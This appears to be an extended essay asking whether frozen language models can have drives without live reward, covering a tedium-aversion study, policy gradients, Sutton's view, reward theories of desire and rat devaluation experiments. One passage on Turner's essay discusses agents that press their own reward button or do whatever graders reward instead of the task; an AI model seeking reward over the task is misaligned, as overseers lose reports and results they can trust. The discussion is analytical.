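# Whether drives can be shown without a live reward channel at inference time

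## Drives, rewards and frozen weights

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or word-piece at a time. Its choices depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. After a model is released, its weights usually stay fixed, and conversations and tests do not change them. Researchers nevertheless find that such models favour some kinds of work over others. This raises the question of whether motivation can survive without learning, which psychologists have rarely needed to ask because animals keep learning for as long as they can be studied.

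In an experiment in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models each went through 900 trials. Each prompt offered two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other, such as alphabetizing ten words or twenty. The model had to write A or B on the first line and then do the job it had picked. Three of the six kinds of job were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures, converting Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). At equal output length, the models usually picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, and the gap tended to be wider in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. *Social Priors* (2026), which reuses this test, describes tedium as the largest known preference in this line of research.

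The only consequence of the model's choice was the work itself. The model received no score, and its weights were identical before the first trial and after the last.

### What reward does in training

A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and training with rewards comes later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes replies to prompts, and a second network, the reward model, scores each reply in place of a human rater. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, and the process repeats with new replies. For mathematics or code, an automatic check of the answer can provide the score instead.

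The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the core of the update, known as the policy gradient, in one line. With a whole reply treated as a single action, it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the reply. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that reply more likely. $A$ is the advantage, which the survey *RLHF* (2025) describes as how much better or worse an action is than the average action in the same situation. The update makes the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

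As an invented example of the rule, suppose a model picks the longer of two lists with probability 0.2, and its trainers score the longer list 1 and the shorter list 0. The average score is then 0.2. Picking the longer list has an advantage of 0.8, so the update makes that pick more likely, while picking the shorter list has an advantage of −0.2, so the update makes that pick less likely and also raises the probability of the longer list. If a single weight $w$ sets this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and the step size is 1, one rewarded pick raises the probability of the longer list from 0.20 to about 0.32.

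Once the updates stop, the probability stays at 0.32, whatever the model picks and however anyone judges the pick. Freezing the weights removes the rule for changing the tendency but keeps the tendency itself.

In standard reward training, the score from each round is used only to calculate a small change to the language model's weights, and the model does not read it. A dog that sits on command, by contrast, gets a biscuit and tastes it. The idea that a model works *for* its reward is therefore a further claim about what training has produced, and it needs separate evidence.

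### Weights, context and the fresh start

A model's reply depends on its weights, its context and chance. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including the record of its own earlier actions. Chance plays a part because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution set by the weights and context. A reply $y$ is thus a draw from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $c$ is the context. Each draw is new, so it cannot carry anything forward. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, conclude that any state of a model is in its weights or its context, unless an experimenter directly alters the computation.

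A chatbot can seem to remember the previous message even though its weights are frozen. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a language model as a function that turns a prompt into an answer and keeps nothing between calls. Chat products therefore include the earlier exchange in the next prompt.

Starting a new conversation with nothing carried over distinguishes a state held in the context from one held in the weights, because it clears the context and leaves the weights unchanged. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, added lines such as "you adore cheese" to a prompt, and the models' choices shifted on tasks involving cheese. If the next conversation omits the line, that source of the shift is gone, but a taste that further training has put into the weights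 would remain.

Many systems write notes to themselves and read them at the start of each session. Schulz and Scheuber count such notes as context, since the model reads them like any other text, so a true fresh start has to exclude them. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a model made four attempts at each of 97 tasks involving simulated customer requests at a bank. After each attempt it learned only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote a short lesson into a searchable store. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with the store as without it, although its weights did not change. (Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory software.) An outside observer would have seen the system's behaviour change in response to its consequences, and could easily have mistaken this for a change in the model.

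Such an arrangement is a live reward channel, meaning that the outcomes of a system's actions change its later behaviour while someone is observing it. The channel can run through the weights, as in training, or through the context alone, as in the bank experiment. Wang and colleagues' trials had neither kind of channel.

Testing a model in a new conversation removes the earlier history, but the test prompt is still context, and its wording can produce a choice that looks like a stable preference. A tendency that belongs to the weights should therefore appear across differently worded prompts as well as across new conversations. The test also works only if the weights are frozen, as they usually are. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that keep updating the weights while the model is in use. In such a system, starting a new conversation does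 not restore the earlier state.

### Drives, habits and extinction

A drive is a standing tendency to work toward a kind of outcome across situations, using means that suit each one. The term does not imply feeling. Wang and colleagues similarly use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models experience anything.

The part about adjusting means matters most in that definition because it separates a drive from a habit. A cue triggers a habit regardless of what the outcome is now worth. A rat that presses a lever out of habit will press it even after the food has lost its appeal. Similarly, many language models lean towards whichever option comes first, or second, regardless of content. When Wang and colleagues offered pairs of occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first one by a factor of 257. That tendency persists across fresh starts, but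 nobody would call it a drive. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and estimated the bias separately to keep it out of their preference scores.

Tedium aversion is a better candidate for a drive, though choosing the shorter of two lists is a narrow behaviour. A model with a drive to avoid tedious work should also avoid it in other ways when it can, such as by writing a script to do the sorting or handing the job to another program. If the tendency appears only when a prompt presents two lists side by side, "habit" may be the more accurate word.

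Extinction is the weakening of a learned behaviour when its reward no longer comes. The psychologist B. F. Skinner discovered it by accident when a pellet dispenser jammed during an experiment. The rat kept pressing its lever without food, and the record of its presses formed a curve that Skinner recognised as new. Experimenters also say a test is "in extinction" when they deliver no reward during it, and this second use causes a good deal of confusion. They run such a test to find out how the animal already tends to behave, before new experience can change that. The first few presses after the jam reflect what the rat had learned earlier, while the later decline is new learning.

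Every one of Wang and colleagues' trials was a test in extinction, since no reward followed. But because the model's weights were frozen, its response could not die out from one separate prompt to the next, which is the other sense of extinction. A rat would eventually have stopped pressing, whereas the model can be given the same pair of lists ten thousand times and will pick the shorter one at the same rate at the end as at the beginning. Its persistence is not a sign of a strong drive, because nothing in the set-up could have weakened even a feeble one.

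Continuing to update the weights does not guarantee extinction either. The advantage in the policy gradient compares each reply's reward with the average. If trainers stop rewarding anything, every reply scores zero, the average falls to zero, and the update becomes zero. This rule weakens a tendency only when some other behaviour scores better.

### Having a drive, showing it, and showing where it came from

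Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the system has a drive, whether a test can show that it does, and whether a test can show how the system acquired the drive or how the drive strengthens or fades.

A system may have a drive that no test has yet revealed, because the right situation never arose or because the test allowed only one way to pursue the outcome. A bias in the answer format can also be mistaken for a drive. Each reply involves a random draw, so one choice proves very little, and the evidence has to come from rates over many runs. For this reason, Wang and colleagues ran 30 trials for every pair of list lengths.

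A thousand trials on a finished model can establish that it avoids tedious work, but not when the avoidance appeared. According to Schulz and Scheuber, tracing the origin requires an identical copy of the model that did not go through the history in question, tested under the same conditions over repeated runs. Software makes this comparison possible in a way that biology does not, because developers can save a copy of the weights, a checkpoint, before training continues. But someone has to have kept the checkpoint and be willing to share it. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models as they stood before the later stages of training, and they acknowledge that they could not test where the preferences came from. They suggest that developers did not instil tedium aversion on purpose, since training often rewards models for doing tedious tasks. That is a reasonable guess about intentions,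 but it doesn't settle whether the aversion came from human text, in which people often complain about such work, or arose as a side effect of some other reward.

### Three views

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that wanting requires continuing feedback, so a system has goals only while it is learning from the outcomes of its actions. A rival view holds that drives outlast the learning that made them. On this view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" (*Reward is not the optimization target*), and the grooves keep guiding behaviour after the reward stops, much as rats in outcome-devaluation tests act on earlier learning when no food arrives. A third view holds that rewards in the prompt are enough, because a model with frozen weights can improve its score when its context lists its earlier attempts and their scores,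 as *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and Wang, 2025) reports.

The two sides disagree partly about what it takes to show a drive. Sutton's side holds that a tendency no outcome can correct is at most what remains of a goal, or an imitation of the goals of the people who wrote the training text. Those who think drives outlast learning see no reason why a system must be open to correction at the moment it acts. They would treat tedium aversion as a real candidate for a drive and ask next whether the system finds new ways to avoid tedium when the old ones fail.

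There is also a dispute about whether a list of past scores in the prompt can give a frozen model a live reward channel. If the list is feedback in the full sense, it can, and Sutton's condition may be met for the length of an episode. The condition fails if the list is only more input to a fixed function. Both sides can agree on every observation, including that the improvement disappears in a fresh context, and still disagree about whether to call it learning.

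This disagreement is partly about definitions, since anyone who defines wanting as being open to correction by outcomes will accept no behaviour of a frozen model as evidence of it. But experiments can test whether a frozen model changes its methods when circumstances change, and whether scores in its context redirect what it works for or only help it do a task it was already attempting. They can also test whether a tendency visible in the finished weights was absent from an earlier checkpoint.

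## The view that wanting requires continuing feedback

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for inventing many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning. In September 2025 he told Patel, a podcast host, that large language models have no goals. His argument starts from the premise that a goal provides a standard of better and worse.

If a squirrel's goal is to get nuts, actions that bring nuts are better than actions that don't. Without that goal, no action is the right one. Reinforcement learning formalizes this by defining the right action as the one that gets reward. Sutton calls the choice of reward arbitrary. It might be winning for a chess player, nuts for a squirrel, or pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general. But he would not call something intelligent if it merely behaves, with no such standard for its actions.

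The standard also has to be available during the system's normal operation. Sutton describes life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence as changing one's actions to increase the rewards. An agent's knowledge is also about this stream, such as which events follow which actions, so later events can correct it. Reward is a small but crucial part of this correction, and the agent learns most of what it knows about the world by acting and seeing what happens. A language model learned from examples of what people wrote in a given situation, but nobody supplies such examples once the model is in use, and nothing in its exchange with a user establishes whether it said the right thing.

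Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if someone asks it to. Sutton accepted that the model would answer, but he argued that a system that really predicts something will adjust when events prove it wrong. If the user replies in a completely unexpected way, the model does not change, so by Sutton's test it has not been surprised.

Patel then suggested that the model's goal is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this cannot be a goal because it does not change the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them ..." That is true of the first stage of training, when the text already exists and the model's predictions cannot change it. It is much less true when a model in use answers a customer or edits a file, because people read its words, programs run them, and the input it gets back depends on what it wrote. Sutton's remark shows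 that the training task was not a goal about the world, but the trained model might still have one.

### Patel's replies and the mathematics exception

In a follow-up essay, Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that imitation and reinforcement learning differ only by degree. Imitation, he says, is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses a token and earns reward according to how good the guess was. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose the model earns 1 for producing $y^*$, the token that really comes next, and 0 for anything else. Averaging the policy gradient over the model's possible guesses gives:

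$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for guess $y$, and the other symbols are as before. Ordinary next-token training moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, so for any one token the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. But both updates need a $y^*$, and a deployed model has no $y^*$ to check its words against. Patel's point therefore narrows the gap between the two ways of training but doesn't address Sutton's complaint about what happens after training.

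Patel also pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes abandon a wrong approach and try another, all within its context. This did not persuade Sutton, and his former student Khurram Javed later explained why such changes should be discounted. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview about the company the two founded, Javed says that new context changes the model's state, but that the model learned how to respond to such a state during training. He does accept Cursor's Tab, a code-completion tool, as an example of continual learning, because its makers gather data from many users and then update the weights, but he complains that one user cannot teach a personal copy anything.

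Patel's most effective reply was that a language model trained with reinforcement learning had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because an agent can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, as in planning, but has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. In mathematics, he said, "they can have a goal to find the proof," and he added that someone in some way gives them that goal.

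This is a considerable concession because a language model can attempt an Olympiad problem with its weights frozen. If it has a goal while doing so, then having a goal does not require the weights to change, although a goal that lasts for one problem is still well short of a drive.

In June 2026 Sutton went further, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He holds that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones, and that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step. He credits Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, with true discovery, since code either passes its tests or fails them. The model in such a tool can run with fixed weights while the tests evaluate its code and the working files store what succeeded.

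Sutton insists on learning that never stops mainly because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. On this view, the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can only approximate it, and must keep adjusting its approximations to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A system unable to learn would never have walked again. But the patients presumably wanted to walk from the start, and the years of learning gave them a new way to do it. The example is therefore good evidence that competence needs continuing feedback, but weaker evidence that wanting does.

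Patel makes a related complaint about the term "world model". If the term excludes any system that learned in the wrong way, he argues, its definition depends on how people think world models have to arise and ignores what the system can do. The same objection applies to "goal". Even if learning history matters, past training might be enough. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which copies given examples, are not. His reason is that reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is as a means to something else. Today's language models have been trained both ways, and freezing their weights does not undo that training.

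### Desire as reward learning

Some philosophers reached a similar view by drawing on brain research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls their theory learning-based. It holds that an organism desires a state of affairs, such as drinking tea, when it uses representations of that state of affairs to drive reward-based learning. Fred Dretske proposed in 1988 that desires determine which states of affairs drive this learning, and Timothy Schroeder developed the idea into a full theory of desire in 2004.

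*In Praise of Desire*, by Arpaly and Schroeder, applies the theory to intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. It describes these as brain states that commonly but not necessarily cause impulses to act. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, quotes their formula that to desire P is "to constitute P as a reward". A reward in this sense is whatever triggers a particular sort of learning. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, a beginner at dancing, steps back to match his partner and she smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that makes the step more likely next time, the smile, or the approval behind it, is a reward for Juan and he desires it.

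Schroeder defines desire by learning, though most people would think first of action, because he wants to identify what causes all of desire's effects. Someone who wants tea tends to put the kettle on, enjoys the thought of a cup and keeps noticing tea tins on other people's shelves. Schroeder concluded that one brain system, which releases the chemical dopamine, is the common cause of action, pleasure and some aspects of thought and attention. On his reading of the evidence, this system's output is a learning signal. Pleasure is a further effect, and rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes. If desire is whatever causes all its familiar effects, then desire is the reward-learning system.

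The theory also handles a case that is a problem for the view that desire is just a disposition to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. The man is disposed to turn on radios, but he does not seem to want them on. If a language model's aversion to tedium consists only of picking the shorter list, the model may be no better a candidate for desire than he is.

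The learning signal depends on two quantities that the reward system keeps computing: the reward arriving now and the reward it expects soon. The reward prediction error, written $\delta$, combines them:

$$\delta = r + V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V_{\text{now}}$ is the reward still expected, and $V_{\text{before}}$ is the reward expected a moment ago. Pober describes a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys earned apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. The juice counts as a reward of 1. Early on, the monkeys did not expect the juice, so $\delta = 1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ when it arrived, and dopamine activity rose. Once they had learned the task, the light raised their expectation from 0 to 1, so $\delta = 0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ at the light. When the juice then arrived, $\delta = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and the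 dopamine system no longer responded.

Sutton describes the same process in chess. Capturing a piece raises a player's estimate of the chance of winning, and that increase reinforces the capture long before the game ends. On his account, continuing feedback can come from an agent's own changing predictions as well as from final results.

Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the received-reward side of the reward system. Pober identifies it with the expected-reward side, so desiring something means that the reward system predicts it will be rewarding. In one of his examples, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. He buys one, his mouth waters, and he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he had not wanted the bar, since it gave him no reward. They can say that he wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it, but Pober thinks it more natural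 to say that Homer very much wanted the bar.

Pober argues mainly from timing. Wanting something shows itself chiefly in trying to get it, and we try before we get. The brain's response to a received reward therefore comes too late to cause the effort that obtained it, whereas the prediction of reward comes early enough. The choice between the two versions also affects how much we should blame addicts. Addictive drugs make the system overestimate the reward to come. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the extra pull as something added to the addict's desire, which makes the addict less blameworthy. For Pober, the inflated prediction is the desire itself, so this excuse fails.

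Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can represent the same thing, such as sunshine in Boston tomorrow. The difference is that a person who believes it will be sunny should revise the belief if the day is grey, while a person who desires sunshine should bring it about if possible.

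### A blocked brain and a paused model

Sutton objects that a language model does not change when something surprises it. Taken strictly as a test for wanting, this would mean that people stop wanting things whenever their learning stops. Schroeder's theory avoids that result by holding that people keep their standing desires, meaning those not at work at the moment, while "asleep, anesthetized, and the like". On his theory, having such a desire means being organised so that representations of its object will help produce reward signals if they occur. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which is still there when its light is off, and the learning signal to the light.

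Suppose a drug stops the connections in Ana's brain from changing for an hour. She wants tea, finds the tin empty and goes to ask a neighbour for some. When she drinks it, her dopamine system responds as usual, but the response has no lasting effect, so she will be no more inclined to ask the neighbour tomorrow. On the better reading of Arpaly and Schroeder, Ana wanted tea throughout, because her brain kept the organisation that ties tea to learning signals and the drug only blocked the effect of those signals. A very literal reader might say that tea was not a reward during that hour because it triggered no learning, but that is hard to reconcile with what Schroeder says about sleepers.

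Permanent damage to that organisation would be different. If Ana somehow kept fetching tea for years afterwards, and changed her route when the shop closed, Schroeder would have to say that she no longer wanted tea for its own sake. That is hard to believe, but it does not affect the case of the temporary drug, because the reward theory requires a capacity for learning, which need not be in use at every moment. Sutton could accept the same amendment and keep most of his argument.

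Suppose an agent of the sort Sutton hopes to build makes its own predictions of reward and has its own rule for changing its weights, and an experimenter switches the updating off for an afternoon. This agent is in Ana's position. If it had desires before the updating stopped, it still has them, so freezing the weights does not by itself remove a desire.

An ordinary language model is a harder case. Its developer could resume training at any time, but that is little evidence that the model can learn. Anyone with a copy of the weights can overwrite them, just as anyone with a soldering iron can alter a radio, which has no capacity to learn. The reward theory requires an existing process in which a system's own representations of an outcome help produce the signal that changes the system. In the usual form of reward training, the score is computed outside the language model, without using the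 model's own representation of the outcome. On a strict reading of the theory, the model therefore lacks desires even during training.

A defender of the theory could count the language model, the reward model and the optimiser as one system. That system uses representations of good replies to drive learning, and a pause in training would resemble Ana's hour. But the combined system would desire high-scoring replies, which may not be what the language model tends to pursue. Tedium aversion may be an example of this mismatch.

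Copies also pose a problem for this view. Suppose one copy of the weights sits on the developer's computers with training paused, and another sits on a laptop with no training software. Given the same prompt, both assign the same probability to every reply. Yet on this view, only the first belongs to a system with desires. This problem doesn't arise for people, because the parts of a person that learn and the parts that act are in the same head.

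Pober's version is somewhat more favorable to frozen models. A network could predict reward each time it runs without being updated, and early enough for the prediction to guide its behavior. But Pober defines the standing state by its role in producing a learning signal, so a prediction connected to no learning mechanism would not qualify. If learning from rewards in the context counts as reward-based learning, a frozen model might have such a mechanism.

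### A creature that can neither act nor feel

The main objection to the reward theory is that it allows desires in a creature that learns in the right way but by its nature cannot move or feel. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, such a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying the sun, minding the clouds or being inclined to do anything about the weather. The philosophers Bratman, Brook and Latham have made versions of this criticism. Almost everything people ordinarily know about desire concerns action and feeling, and they don't learn the word by studying reinforcement.

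Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, a category whose make-up science has to discover. People recognised water as the clear liquid in rivers before chemists found that it is H₂O. On this view, action and pleasure similarly help researchers locate desire in the brain, but desire does not consist of them. Pober, who shares this approach, explains its risk. If the familiar effects of a mental state turn out to come from brain systems with little in common, scientists should stop using the term as the name of a single kind.

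So the reply depends on disputed neuroscience. A reviewer of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that dopamine signals also carry information about novelty and uncertainty, and cites a finding that 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant stimuli such as pain. The reviewer also objects that Schroeder conflates two meanings of "reward". In everyday speech a reward is something people earn and knowingly work for, while in the laboratory it is anything that strengthens the behaviour before it. Schroeder needs the two to be the same for a theory of reinforcement to reveal the nature of desire. The theory also has the awkward implication that a hungry child reaching for a bread roll wants it only as a means to keeping the body's chemistry steady.

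Even if Schroeder is right about the brain, his argument does not transfer easily to language models. He based desire on learning rather than action because he thought that a single system underlies both in animals. A frozen model keeps choosing though its weights no longer change, so that shared system gives no reason to let learning decide whether the model has desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) concludes that language agents, which add memory and planning to a language model, can have desires. It relies mainly on theories about dispositions and internal representations, and does not test the reward theory.

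Defenders of this view can reply that what a frozen model has is not wanting, just as a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemistry would not be water. This is consistent, but they then need another word for whatever makes a frozen model turn down the longer list.

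## The view that drives outlast the learning that made them

On the rival view, whatever makes a frozen model turn down the longer list is a drive, which learning builds and which then works without further learning. Whether a tendency amounts to wanting depends on how it operates now, not on how the system acquired it.

Frozen weights keep their tendencies, so part of this view is easy to grant. But tics and habits can also outlast the learning that produced them. Defenders of the view have to show that a leftover tendency can lead to the same outcome by new means, and that it can change when the outcome becomes more or less worth having, even without a new reward to train the change. Philosophers have tried to define such a tendency, and the best evidence that one can exist comes from studies of rats.

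### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory of desire defines it without reference to learning. In its simplest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. For example, Janet may crave a yellow mango when she has none in the house and can't face a trip to the shop. Under this theory, she desires one even though she isn't trying to get it, because she would if it were more convenient.

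A disposition can exist without being exercised, just as glass is fragile even when nothing hits it. Likewise, a frozen model stored on a disk keeps its disposition to pick the shorter list, and any two copies of its weights share that disposition. The pair of copies that was a problem for the reward theory is therefore not a problem for this view.

However, the simple form counts some dispositions as desires when they aren't. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to. In work from 1987 and 1994, the philosopher Michael Smith defends a version on which desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet will try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. The woman won't start rushing her words if someone tells her that rushing will make her stutter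 more, so Smith's version doesn't count her as wanting to stutter.

Smith's version comes close to the definition of a drive as a tendency that adjusts its means. A model's bias towards whichever option comes first resembles the stutter. Tedium aversion would pass Smith's test if a model learned from its prompt about a new way to get out of tedious work and then used it. "Belief" here need only mean that the model uses information in its context about what each action leads to.

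Some cases are still awkward for the theory. Quinn's man who turns on every radio passes the test if he would fetch a ladder to reach a radio on a high shelf. A defender of the theory can accept that he wants the radios on, odd as that is, or can add a requirement, such as a disposition to feel pleasure, which nobody knows how to check in a language model. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. The player does what he believes will cause a double fault, even though he doesn't want one.

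Ruth Millikan and David Papineau offer a variant that handles the case of the tennis player. They define a desire as a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it, and losing the point is not part of the function of a worried belief. Such functions usually come from history, as the heart's function comes from what hearts did for earlier animals. In a trained model, past learning would therefore matter, but it wouldn't have to continue, and freezing the weights would leave the function intact. The variant would also exclude some tendencies that steer behaviour. If tedium aversion arose as a by-product that training never favoured, it would have no function and so wouldn't count as a desire.

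Other philosophers object that judging something to be good can move people to act, just as desire can. The list experiments are ambiguous in the same way. A model might pick the shorter list because it treats short answers as better for the user, and its choices would look the same as if it were averse to sorting words. No theory of action resolves this ambiguity, but an experiment could separate the two explanations by making the longer list clearly more useful.

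### Reward as the cause of a drive

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues that even if rewards build a system's drives, the finished system won't necessarily want reward. Turner gives the example of buying pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a learning process in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: the shop is nearby, it will be fun to see everyone, the slice is in front of me. Hardly any of those thoughts concerned reward, so the process strengthens a tendency to go out for pizza.

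The policy gradient bears this out, since the score only scales the update and nothing in the equation requires the model to represent it.

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reinforce it for putting rubbish in a bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but so far training has strengthened only its ways of spotting and collecting rubbish. A robot with a drive to clear rubbish even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would retrain the robot to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one of them.

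Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selection also can't distinguish between things that always occur together. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

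Critics have focused most on cases where graders mistakenly reward something other than doing the task. An agent that understands its situation and does whatever it expects the grader to reward will outscore one that tries to do the job, so training should favour the reward-seeking agent over time. Turner's essay also covers only methods that adjust a policy directly from its scores, and he accepts that an agent built to plan for maximum reward would pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted to an online forum in October 2024, reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

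Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. At the time, he pictured agents that begin reward training knowing nothing about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a lot of text about reward before reward training begins.

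The critics have a good case about what a model might come to want, but their argument does not support the idea that the model stops wanting it when the rewards stop. Suppose training did produce a model that works for high scores, and its developers then froze the weights and switched off the scoring. The model would still write whatever it expected a grader to like, because that expectation can guide its choices even when there is no grader. The dispute is about what the model is driven to pursue, and the drive persists on either view.

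Turner's argument leaves a different gap. He recommends thinking of trained agents as "executing behaviors downstream of past reinforcement", which could describe a habit as well as a drive. If anything, a groove sounds more like a habit. Psychologists have had a way to distinguish the two for more than forty years.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by making the rat ill after it ate that food. The experimental group learned to avoid the food they had worked for, and the control group learned to avoid the other food. Finally, all the rats got the lever back, with neither food available.

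The rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed less. General illness can't explain this, because both groups had been ill, and a difference in experience with the foods can't either, because every rat had eaten both. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same in an experiment where the two foods came on separate days and in another where they alternated strictly within each session.

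No rat had ever pressed the lever and received food it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is bad. It did so at the moment of acting, with no outcome to guide it.

This is why the test has to omit the food. If disliked food arrived after a press, it would punish the pressing directly, and even a rat pressing purely out of habit would slow down. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports this effect. Rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the others when tested without it, but once pressing brought the food again, those that had trained without a dopamine-blocking drug pressed less than the controls. In the test without food, the rats with the aversion also visited the food tray less often. The same animal can thus be habitual in one behaviour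 and guided by the outcome in another, which is a reason not to ask whether a language model as a whole runs on drives or on habits.

Rats that have had a lot of practice pressing a lever for food often keep pressing it after poison has put them off the food. The psychologist Christopher Adams discovered this effect, and many later experiments reproduced it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates such an experiment with simple numbers, which also show why a rat might keep pressing. In the simulation, pressing the lever and then going to the food tray earns a reward of 1, until poison makes the food worth −1.

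A rat that looks ahead works out that pressing leads to food and the food is now worth −1, so it stops. A rat could instead rely on a stored value for pressing, built up over many rewarded presses, with no record of what the reward was. This value was close to 1 before the poisoning and stays close to 1 afterwards, because only pressing and getting bad food can change it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain why a brain might use both methods. Looking ahead makes good use of limited experience but takes a lot of computation. A stored value takes many trials to become accurate but can then be used immediately. Looking ahead should therefore dominate early in training, and stored values should take over with practice.

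Dayan and Berridge also suggest that some overtrained rats may still be acting for an outcome. With long training, a rat's representation of a particular food might blur into something like "tasty food". An aversion to watermelon would then not affect the blurred representation, and the rat would keep working until it next tasted watermelon. In principle, an experiment could distinguish this from acting on a stored value. For example, a person drawn by an unidentified cooking smell in London can lose interest after reading that the city's street food is unhygienic, because the news changes what the smell might lead to. If the smell only had a stored value attached to it, the news would not change that value.

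If that is right, behavior that persists after devaluation may reflect a drive with a less specific object than the experimenter assumed, so persistence doesn't prove habit.

The amount of practice also doesn't determine whether rats keep pressing for a reward that has lost its value. In a study by Thrailkill and colleagues, described in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, rats could earn pellets only while a tone was on. Whether they had trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions, they pressed less after the pellets had become aversive. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals with at least 100 sessions of training still pressed less for alcohol if they had just had some. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) let rats eat their fill of the training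 food before a three-minute test without rewards. Rats with 8 days of training pressed less as a result, but rats with 2 or 16 days did not.

The rat experiments give little support to the idea that heavy reward training leaves a language model with only habits. Language models need their own version of the test, in which training first rewards an action that earns some outcome, and the context then makes that outcome worthless.

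Outcome devaluation gives qualified support to the view that drives outlast the learning that made them. The rats needed no new reward for pressing, but they did need to learn, through an illness between training and test, that the food had lost value.

### Wanting salt for the first time

Evidence from sodium appetite removes that qualification. When the body runs short of sodium, a salty taste that was disgusting becomes pleasant. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt and almost never run short, so experimenters can induce a shortage the rats have never experienced.

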